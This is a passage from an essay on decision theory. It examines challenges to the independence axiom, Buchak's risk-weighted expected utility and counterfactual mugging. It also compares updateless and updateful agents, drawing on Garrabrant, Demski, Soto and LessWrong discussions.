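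His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much better than either city. Alice would like California about as much as Boston. They will move to California if he gets the offer, and they need a plan in case he doesn't.

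Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following ones fit his description. Alice's are 0.6 for Atlanta and 0.2 for each of the other places. Bob's are 0.1 for Atlanta, 0.7 for Boston and 1 for California.

| Option | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Fair coin between Atlanta and Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
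| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The couple prefer a coin toss to either city. An expected utility maximiser can't have this preference, because it values a mixture at the average of its parts. The geometric mean is higher when the two numbers are closer together, and the coin brings them closer by giving each spouse a chance of the preferred city.

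They also prefer Boston to Atlanta when either would be certain, but prefer Atlanta when there is an 80% chance of California instead. This violates independence, because that chance is the same in both plans. If we averaged Alice's and Bob's utilities, Boston would be better both times, by 0.45 to 0.35 without California and by 0.57 to 0.55 with it.

If the offer doesn't come, someone might try to exploit the couple by offering to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They refuse, because they still rank plans as they did before they heard about the job. They can also explain their refusal better than the agent that kept ticket B after the coin landed heads. Bob's preferences are satisfied very well in the worlds where he gets the job, so it seems fair to favour Alice's in the others.

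Bob may not find this comforting if he ends up in Atlanta without the job. A critic can also suggest that Bob compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both of them better off. Garrabrant assumes that they can't do this efficiently, and he chose a large decision to make that assumption plausible.

Another objection is that the couple are two agents with a rule for settling disputes, and such a rule needn't satisfy the axioms for one agent's preferences. Critics support this with Harsanyi's theorem, under which a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy independence, so it can't show that they should. Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for one person to balance different kinds of preferences as the couple do. How far the case applies to individual agents depends on whether a person's preferences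 have claims to fair treatment, as Alice and Bob do.

### What belongs in the outcome

A defender of independence can try to explain the couple's choices by describing the outcomes more fully. Moving to Atlanta after missing out on a job in California may be a different outcome from moving to Atlanta when there was never a job. If the couple's utilities depend on this difference, they can prefer Boston in one case and Atlanta in the other without violating independence.

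To match the couple's choices, each outcome has to include the probability p that they gave to the offer, as well as whether there was a possible job. With the utilities above, the couple prefer Atlanta as their alternative to California if p is above 2/9, and Boston if it is below. An expected utility maximiser whose outcomes mention only the failed application would pick the same city at every value of p below 1, since p affects how likely the maximiser is to need the alternative but not which alternative is better. Once outcomes include p, though, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the couple to rank lotteries that can't exist, such as a certainty of "Atlanta, after an 80% chance of California".

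An updateless agent with a fixed prior has only one value of p. If p is 80%, a utility function that records only the failed application can explain the agent's choice of Atlanta. To test this explanation, we would have to know what the agent would have chosen with a different prior.

Elliott Thornley similarly defends independence against the Allais preferences in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. Someone who gets nothing when there was only a 1% chance of it may feel especially disappointed. Getting nothing with this disappointment is a different outcome from getting nothing without it, so preferring the certain $1 million doesn't violate independence.

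Another commenter proposed a way to test this. Suppose the money goes to a charity you value, and you will never find out how much it received. You then have nothing to be disappointed about. If you still prefer a certain million for the charity, but prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, disappointment can't explain your preferences. One reader reported that he would still choose this way, but neither the commenter nor Thornley knew of a study. The discussion then turned to whether a charity gets less benefit from each additional million. This doesn't affect the test. If we give no money a utility of 0, the preference for the certain million requires

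0.11 · u(1 million) > 0.10 · u(5 million)

and the other preference requires the reverse, whatever the charity can do with the money.

*On The Independence Axiom* objects to the whole strategy. If outcomes can include any fact about the context, no choice can violate independence, so the axiom can't show that any choice is irrational. If outcomes include only things like money or lives saved, the axiom does rule out some preferences, but these include Allais's, which the paper treats as reasonable.

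Fallenstein suggests a way to limit redescription. A parent has one old car and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If the parent is indifferent between the children, independence seems to forbid this preference. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be equally happy to let the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher decide, if each child had a 50% chance of being chosen. If not, the parent cares about the method of choosing as well as the probabilities. The method is a fact about the world, so it belongs in the outcome.

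We can use her question as a general test by keeping the probabilities the same and changing how chance enters. If the agent's preference changes, we have independent evidence that the outcomes left something out. If the parent accepts any procedure that gives each child an even chance, but still prefers them to giving the car to one child directly, we have no such evidence. The parent seems to value the probabilities themselves. The couple are like this too, since they evaluate each plan only by its probabilities.

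Fallenstein would say that such a parent has made a mistake, because a 50% chance isn't a feature of the world that anyone can steer towards. The parent's belief that each child had a 50% chance is one, but Fallenstein doubts that this is what the parent wants. With this restriction, independence again rules out some preferences. But much of what it rules out now depends on the claim that an agent may care only about what happens and never about how likely it was, which is close to what Garrabrant denies.

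### Three prices for paying Omega

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility as a standard of rationality on which an agent may care about risk in this way. Thornley points out in the same discussion that the theory began as a description of how people behave, under the name rank-dependent utility. Another commenter compares her view with egalitarianism. An egalitarian can reject a world in which a few people are extremely well off and everyone else does badly, even if the average is high. An agent can likewise reject a gamble that is very good for a few of its possible future selves and bad for the rest.

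For a lottery with two outcomes, Buchak's theory starts with the utility of the worse one and adds a share of the improvement. If the better outcome y has probability p and the worse outcome is x, the lottery is worth

u(x) + r(p) · (u(y) − u(x))

where r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a ½ chance of improvement counts for only ¼ of it.

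We can apply this to counterfactual mugging by replacing the $10,000 with a prize of Z dollars. Paying is then an even chance of losing $100 or gaining Z, and refusing is $0 for certain. Here are three updateless agents that all rank these policies by the same prior:

- **Linear utility.** Paying is worth ½Z − 50, so the agent pays if Z is above $100.
- **Logarithmic utility, with wealth of $1,000.** Paying is better if ½ ln(1,000 + Z) + ½ ln 900 is more than ln 1,000. This means that (1,000 + Z) × 900 must exceed 1,000², so Z must be above about $111.
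- **Buchak's rule, with r(p) = p² and linear utility.** Paying is worth −100 + ¼(Z + 100), so the agent pays if Z is above $300.

All three agents pay in Nesov's version, where the prize is $10,000. With a prize of $200, the agent that follows Buchak's rule refuses and the other two pay. With a prize of $105, only the agent with linear utility pays. So an updateless agent may refuse Omega because it doesn't think the gamble is worth the risk.

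Only Buchak's rule violates independence. The agent with logarithmic utility also dislikes risk, but because each extra dollar matters less to it as it gets richer, and it still averages utilities in the ordinary way. The same distinction matters for agents that maximise the long-run growth of their wealth, which *On The Independence Axiom* presents as violating the axiom. A commenter replied that these agents choose as if they had logarithmic utility, which satisfies it. The author answered that this is true only when gains multiply the agent's wealth, and that the agent should use linear utility when gains are added to it. If the agent switches between utility functions in this way, its attitude to a gamble can depend on what else is in the lottery.

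To see the violation in Buchak's rule, suppose the prize is $200 and we add another fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets $1,000 whatever its policy, and Omega never appears. If it lands tails, the agent faces the same mugging as before. Refusing now gives an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, which the rule values at ¼ × 1,000 = 250. Paying gives a ¼ chance of losing $100, a ¼ chance of $200 and a ½ chance of $1,000. With three outcomes, the rule adds each step up in turn, weighted by the square of the chance of getting at least that far:

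−100 + (¾)² × 300 + (½)² × 800 = 268.75

The agent now pays, and would do so for any prize above $140, although the added coin does not change Omega's offer. The other two agents still require prizes above $100 and about $111.

Someone who accepts independence will ask why $1,000 that the agent gets under either policy should make it more willing to pay Omega. A defender of Buchak's rule can answer that a policy of paying now has only a ¼ chance of leaving the agent $100 poorer, down from ½.

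## Decisions beyond the one in view

When the agent in Nesov's argument chooses a policy, it already has a prior, preferences and an accurate description of its problem. These must have come from somewhere, such as its own experience, evolution or a designer, and the agent may have more thinking to do after it chooses. If the choice is one episode in a longer history, there may be other decisions for it to be consistent with after all.

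### Learning about Omega

In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why anyone should pay in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed tails. He accepted that an agent should commit to paying in future cases, but he wanted a reason for it to pay in the current case, when it has made no commitment and has never thought about such cases.

Demski replied that an agent that appears from nowhere, faces one problem and disappears has not learned anything, including how to reason. Such an agent "can do anything at all", so refusing to pay would be reasonable, as would any other behaviour. In his view, we can learn from a decision problem only if an agent could have become confident that it was in that problem.

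The agent need not have met Omega before. Leong pointed out that it could watch other agents or hear from a trustworthy witness. Demski agreed, but he expects an agent that learns this way to generalise from similar situations, and so to treat the new problem much as if it were one of a series. He thinks this is clearest for uncertainty about mathematics. A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, gets better at one problem by working on many others.

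Demski's argument doesn't require the game to repeat, since an agent may learn about Omega indirectly and meet it only once. It differs from Yudkowsky's familiar argument, reported in the encyclopedia entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, that an agent that faces the problem repeatedly should pay because this raises its chance of gaining $10,000 in the next round. Even an updateful agent can accept Yudkowsky's reason.

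On this view, coherence relates an agent's answer to one problem to its answers to similar problems over the whole course of its learning. Demski compares the agent to a forecaster who keeps hedging for a while as the evidence comes in. The requirement is weak, because the agent may refuse a finite number of muggings as long as it eventually stops refusing, and we can't call any one refusal a mistake. So Demski in effect accepts that a truly isolated decision has nothing to be coherent with, but he doubts that such a decision tells us anything about rational agents.

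Learning does not supply the independence axiom either. An agent that follows Buchak's rule, with each chance squared, can learn that a coin is fair as well as any other agent can. But its choices may depend on how many problems it considers together. Suppose the prize on heads is $200 instead of $10,000, utility equals dollars, and the agent must either always pay or never pay. In three independent muggings, always paying gives a ⅛ chance of losing $300, a ⅜ chance of breaking even, a ⅜ chance of gaining $300 and a ⅛ chance of gaining $600. The rule values this at

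−300 + 300 × [(⅞)² + (½)² + (⅛)²] ≈ 9.4

The same calculation gives −25 for one mugging and −12.5 for two, so the agent refuses to pay when there are one or two muggings but pays when there are three. An expected utility maximiser with linear utility values each mugging at $50 however many there are.

An agent that generalised from the series would also pay when it met Omega only once. A defender of Buchak's rule would call this a mistake, because the series spreads the risk and the single mugging doesn't. We can require the same answer in both cases only if we assume separability again, this time between problems instead of between the two outcomes of one coin toss.

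### Putting an agent into a problem

In a 2026 essay, Demski tries to say more exactly when an agent can be in a problem. He is responding to people who see no real conflict between updateful and updateless theories because the two answer different questions. On their view, an updateful theory identifies the best action given what the agent now knows, while an updateless theory identifies the best policy to have. Demski attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann and finds something similar in William MacAskill's criticism of functional decision theory.

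Demski defines a decision point as an agent's current beliefs, preferences and available actions. Someone who thinks of decision theory as advice starts from a decision point, but Demski prefers to think like a designer. A decision procedure takes any decision point and returns an action. A decision problem takes a decision procedure and returns a result, along with a record of what happened. Working out the result may involve applying the procedure at several decision points, including ones that a predictor only imagines.

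The smoking lesion problem shows the difference. In this standard problem, a lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A causal agent smokes. But if it knows that agents like itself smoke whether or not they have the lesion, it can't also believe that its own smoking is evidence that it will get cancer. Either the statistics linking smoking to cancer are wrong or they don't apply to it. So such an agent, if its beliefs are accurate, could never be in the situation the problem describes.

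In transparent Newcomb, suppose a perfect predictor fills the second box if and only if the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing that box empty. An agent that would leave the $1,000 never sees an empty box, so we can't put it in a situation where it sees one and must choose. But we can put any procedure into the problem as a whole by working out what it would do on seeing an empty box, filling the box accordingly, and letting it choose. We can't do the same for the smoking lesion. We can't see this difference from a list of beliefs and actions, because the beliefs are consistent in both cases.

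In the earlier version of the problem, the predictor checks only how the agent would respond to a full box, so an agent that sees an empty box has no reason to leave the $1,000.

Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the probabilities the problem gives the procedure match what happens when the procedure faces it. He thinks we usually shouldn't criticise a procedure for its behaviour in a problem that isn't calibrated for it, because the procedure would never face that problem. He quotes David Lewis for the opposing view, that decision theory should also advise agents that are wrong about themselves.

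Calibration comes in two versions. The looser one allows Omega to ask what an agent would do on seeing tails even though the coin landed heads. The stricter one requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate inside Omega's imagination as well, so an agent that sees tails has to consider that it may be a simulation. This lets an updateful agent pay. Suppose Omega simulates the agent only when the coin lands heads. An agent that sees tails gives probability ½ to being the simulation and ½ to being real. If it cares about what the real agent receives, paying is worth

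½ × 10,000 + ½ × (−100) = 4,950

which is also the value of the policy from the prior. What has to fit together here is the behaviour of two copies of one procedure, one simulated and one real.

The stricter version makes the agent's choice depend on simulations that Omega never uses. Suppose Omega also runs a simulation on tails and ignores the result. A causal agent might keep a probability of ½ for tails and divide it equally between being the real agent and being the unused simulation. Its action has a ½ chance of producing the prize and only a ¼ chance of costing $100, so it would pay for any prize above $50. Without the unused simulation, it would require a prize above $100, as an updateless agent does in both cases. Demski considers the looser version more general for now, but he can imagine concluding that the two are equally expressive.

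Demski says that if we accept the looser version and judge procedures by their average result, the two theories address the same question, and one-boxing and paying Omega are simply better. But this conclusion depends heavily on judging by the average. Counterfactual mugging is calibrated for an agent that refuses, because such an agent sees tails half the time and knows that heads would have brought it nothing. Someone who wants to judge the agent's refusal from the tails branch can accept everything Demski says about calibration and still reject the average.

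### Different selves

*You're Not One "You"* defends the view that the theories answer different questions by dividing the agent into several people. In its version of the mugging, an agent wins $2 on heads if a predictor expects it to pay $1 on tails. The essay compares this with a case in which someone offers the coin toss to Alice, but Bob wins the $2 on heads if the predictor expects Clare to pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. She wants Clare to pay, since Bob and Clare together would gain 50 cents on average. Clare refuses, and nobody would call that irrational.

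The essay suggests that an agent before the toss, after heads and after tails may be related like Alice, Bob and Clare. The three are more alike than strangers, but they need not want the same thing. If the agent pays before the toss to bind its later self, it is doing what anyone might do when dealing with a person whose aims differ from their own.

This also affects how we compare theories. A defender of updatelessness points out that agents that pay Omega do better on average. According to the essay, this average is taken from Alice's position, so it can't justify choosing that position. The essay considers the opposite argument equally circular, since an updateful agent does better only from the position of the agent that has seen tails. It concludes that there may be no neutral answer.

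DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, makes the same complaint about transparent Newcomb. An agent that sees the million might claim to be choosing the policy that earns the most money, which is one-boxing. But one-boxing earns the most only from the point of view of an agent still unsure what the box contains, and this agent is no longer unsure. If it would have been better to take one box, the fault lies with the earlier self for not binding the later one. *On Functional Decision Theory* adds that an agent can act rationally and still end up poorer than one that doesn't. It holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million.

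Demski had already answered the charge of circularity in his discussion with Leong. He argued that people who study decision theory are thinking ahead, to guide what they will do later. At that point the coin could still land either way, so they should prefer the procedure that does better on average. Leong called this an attempt at proof by definition. He agreed that agents should pay, but preferred to rely on the symmetrical version of the mugging, where an agent that always pays ends up richer whichever way the coin lands.

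That version makes the comparison with strangers harder to defend. The updateful agents on heads and on tails both refuse, although each would be better off if both paid. If they are strangers, this is a failure to cooperate that is familiar from game theory, but if they are one person, it is a predictable loss in every possible world. A defender of the different-selves view can accept this, but the view then gives us little reason to call the collection of selves an agent.

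### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski's other argument in the 2026 essay starts from this last point. An agent found in nature, he says, has many parts that serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. The parts may occasionally conflict, but an agent is mostly a collection of things that work together. He thinks the same is true of an agent's decisions, so good advice for one decision point shouldn't make it work against the others.

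Coherence in this sense is a relation between one agent's decision points. Demski first suggests formalising it as Pareto optimality, which requires that no other procedure be better by the preferences of one decision point without being worse by those of another. He considers this a reasonable formalisation but not the only one.

In the symmetrical mugging, the test rules out refusing on both sides, because the agent prefers the result of paying at both decision points. In the original mugging, the test doesn't settle whether to pay. If the agent that has seen tails cares only about the tails world, paying makes that agent $100 worse off, so refusing is Pareto optimal. Paying is also Pareto optimal if the agent's preferences before the toss count too.

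The test also applies to Gustafsson's money pump for an agent with Allais's preferences. Paying a cent to avoid the later exchange fails the test, because the agent would rather keep ticket B for free, both before the toss and after heads. But the test permits keeping B, which the agent prefers before the toss, or taking A, which it prefers after heads. Since keeping B is allowed, an agent can always pass the test and still violate independence.

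Demski also has a less finished idea that builds on his proposal for bargaining between hypotheses about what is valuable. An agent may have different beliefs about what matters at different decision points, and so act on different preferences, while still trying to answer the same larger question. It might treat how Omega's coin landed as part of this question, because it wants good things to happen in the real world and not in some other one, and so it may refuse to pay. At the extremes, an agent that treats every fact as relevant to what it should value becomes completely updateful, and one that has no doubt about what it values becomes completely updateless.

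So in the essay, whether an agent must pay Omega depends on what the agent's decisions have in common, and there is no general proof that it must. The defenders of separate selves also think we have to settle what the decisions have in common first, but they disagree with Demski about the default. Demski assumes a shared purpose unless there is a reason to divide it, while according to *You’re Not One “You”* there is no reason to expect one in advance.

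### Identity without a joint decision

A comment below *You're Not One "You"* proposes another way to connect separate decisions. It starts from Nesov's argument about single decisions, then adds that some consistency between actions and preferences seems like a natural principle in its own right, even if it doesn't take the form of expected utility.

According to the comment, an updateless agent's actions cohere because a single decision directs them all, although each action may look wrong by itself. No such decision directs an updateful agent's actions, so if they still cohere, it must be because of some other kind of shared identity. The comment suggests introducing an entity that includes all these actions and is the source of their consistent preferences, but doesn't choose the actions together.

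For example, a guest may visit the café every week and choose a drink each time without a plan for the year. If she always takes coffee over tea, her choices express a stable preference. We can therefore treat her as one person without supposing that she once compared all possible sequences of drinks. Coherence here connects choices at different times through a preference they share.

Updating doesn't guarantee this kind of coherence. The agent with Allais's preferences updates after the toss and wants to reverse the exchange it made before. The shared preference therefore has to be defined, and there are several ways to do this. If every action must maximise the same expected utility function, updateful actions will cohere in ordinary problems, but this assumes what we wanted to derive. If the actions only have to reflect the same ranking of sure outcomes, even the agent with Allais's preferences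 counts as coherent, since it always prefers more money to less. The comment doesn't specify either definition, and it describes the shared identity as a motivation for a further theory.

A stable preference can be recognised from an agent's actions, which Nesov had found missing from pure updatelessness. An updateless agent may give Omega $100 and yet refuse a beggar who asks for the same amount, and we cannot tell that both actions come from the same agent unless we know its policy. We could recognise the café guest's preference from her choices alone. But we could also recognise a stable preference in an agent that would refuse on both sides of the symmetrical mugging, so such a preference does not guarantee that an agent's actions serve each other well.

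### Deciding how much to know

An ideal updateless agent picks its policy before it knows anything and never decides again. Real agents can't do this, if only because there are too many policies. If an agent will see ten coin flips and then choose between two actions, a policy assigns an action to each of the 1,024 possible sequences. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such policies, a number with 309 digits.

A smaller agent has to start from a prior that already contains some knowledge, and someone has to decide how much. Demski thinks it is sensible to refuse a mugging that depends on the first digit of pi, since everyone setting out the problem already knows that digit. He gives no general rule for later digits. If a causal agent rewrites itself to become updateless, what it knows then determines which muggings it will later pay in. The same is true if its designers write the prior for it. He also warns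 that many details of his argument for paying fail when the agent's reasoning is limited.

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, describes it as a trade-off between the benefits of using information and the strategic benefits of ignoring it. Suppose Omega's game depends on the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega gives $1,000 to agents that would have paid had it been odd. For an agent that considers both equally likely, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450. An agent that works out the digit and acts on what it learns will refuse to pay if the digit is odd, so it gets nothing either way.

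But the digit may be useful for another decision. Suppose the agent will also appear on a quiz show that pays q dollars for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even.

| What the agent does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Never works out the digit | 450 + ½q |
| Works it out and uses it everywhere | q |
| Works it out and uses it only in the quiz | 450 + q |

The last policy is the best, and an updateless agent that foresees both situations will adopt it. For this reason, Yudkowsky objected to Soto that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, since it can learn whatever it likes and respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent usually doesn't know in advance where information will help and where it will hurt. If it has to adopt one rule for the digit without foreseeing the details, it should use the digit everywhere if it expects q to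 be above $900, and ignore the digit everywhere if it expects q to be below $900.

The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to use. If that choice depends on what the agent learned, the agent has given up the strategic benefit. If it doesn't, the agent is still relying on its earlier judgement.

Other agents make this more dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but the worst result is for both to go straight. If one driver will swerve whenever she learns that the other is committed to going straight, the other gains by committing first. She can be put at this disadvantage merely by thinking about what the other driver will do. A driver who notices this after three seconds of thought may commit to going straight before she learns any more. If both drivers commit,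 they crash. Yet committing may have been the best policy according to each driver's prior, because she thought the other would probably swerve.

Soto concludes that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its beliefs, which information to act on. Agents with different priors will adopt different rules, so they may fail to cooperate. One commenter proposed updating on calculations but not on observations, which would at least never discourage an agent from thinking. Soto doubted that the two kinds of information can be cleanly separated, and noted that other agents might still try to profit from not updating on calculations.

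There are therefore many agents between the fully updateful and the fully updateless, which update on some things and not on others. Garrabrant guesses that machine-learned systems are probably not updateless, though self-modifying ones might become so. That guess is compatible with some systems being partly updateless.

For such an agent, coherence also applies across the stages of its reasoning. If it always follows its earliest prior, its decisions fit together, but it keeps any mistakes in that prior. Always following its latest beliefs corrects the mistakes but loses the $450. Demski suggests that when an agent acquires new concepts, it could carry over its prior along with its current beliefs, so that it can revise both.

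Each time an agent revises its prior, it ranks policies anew and so faces another decision. An agent with Allais's preferences may have paid a cent to trade ticket A for ticket B before the coin toss, then revised its prior after the coin landed heads. Whether it now pays another cent to get ticket A back depends on whether the revised prior still includes the branch in which the coin landed tails.
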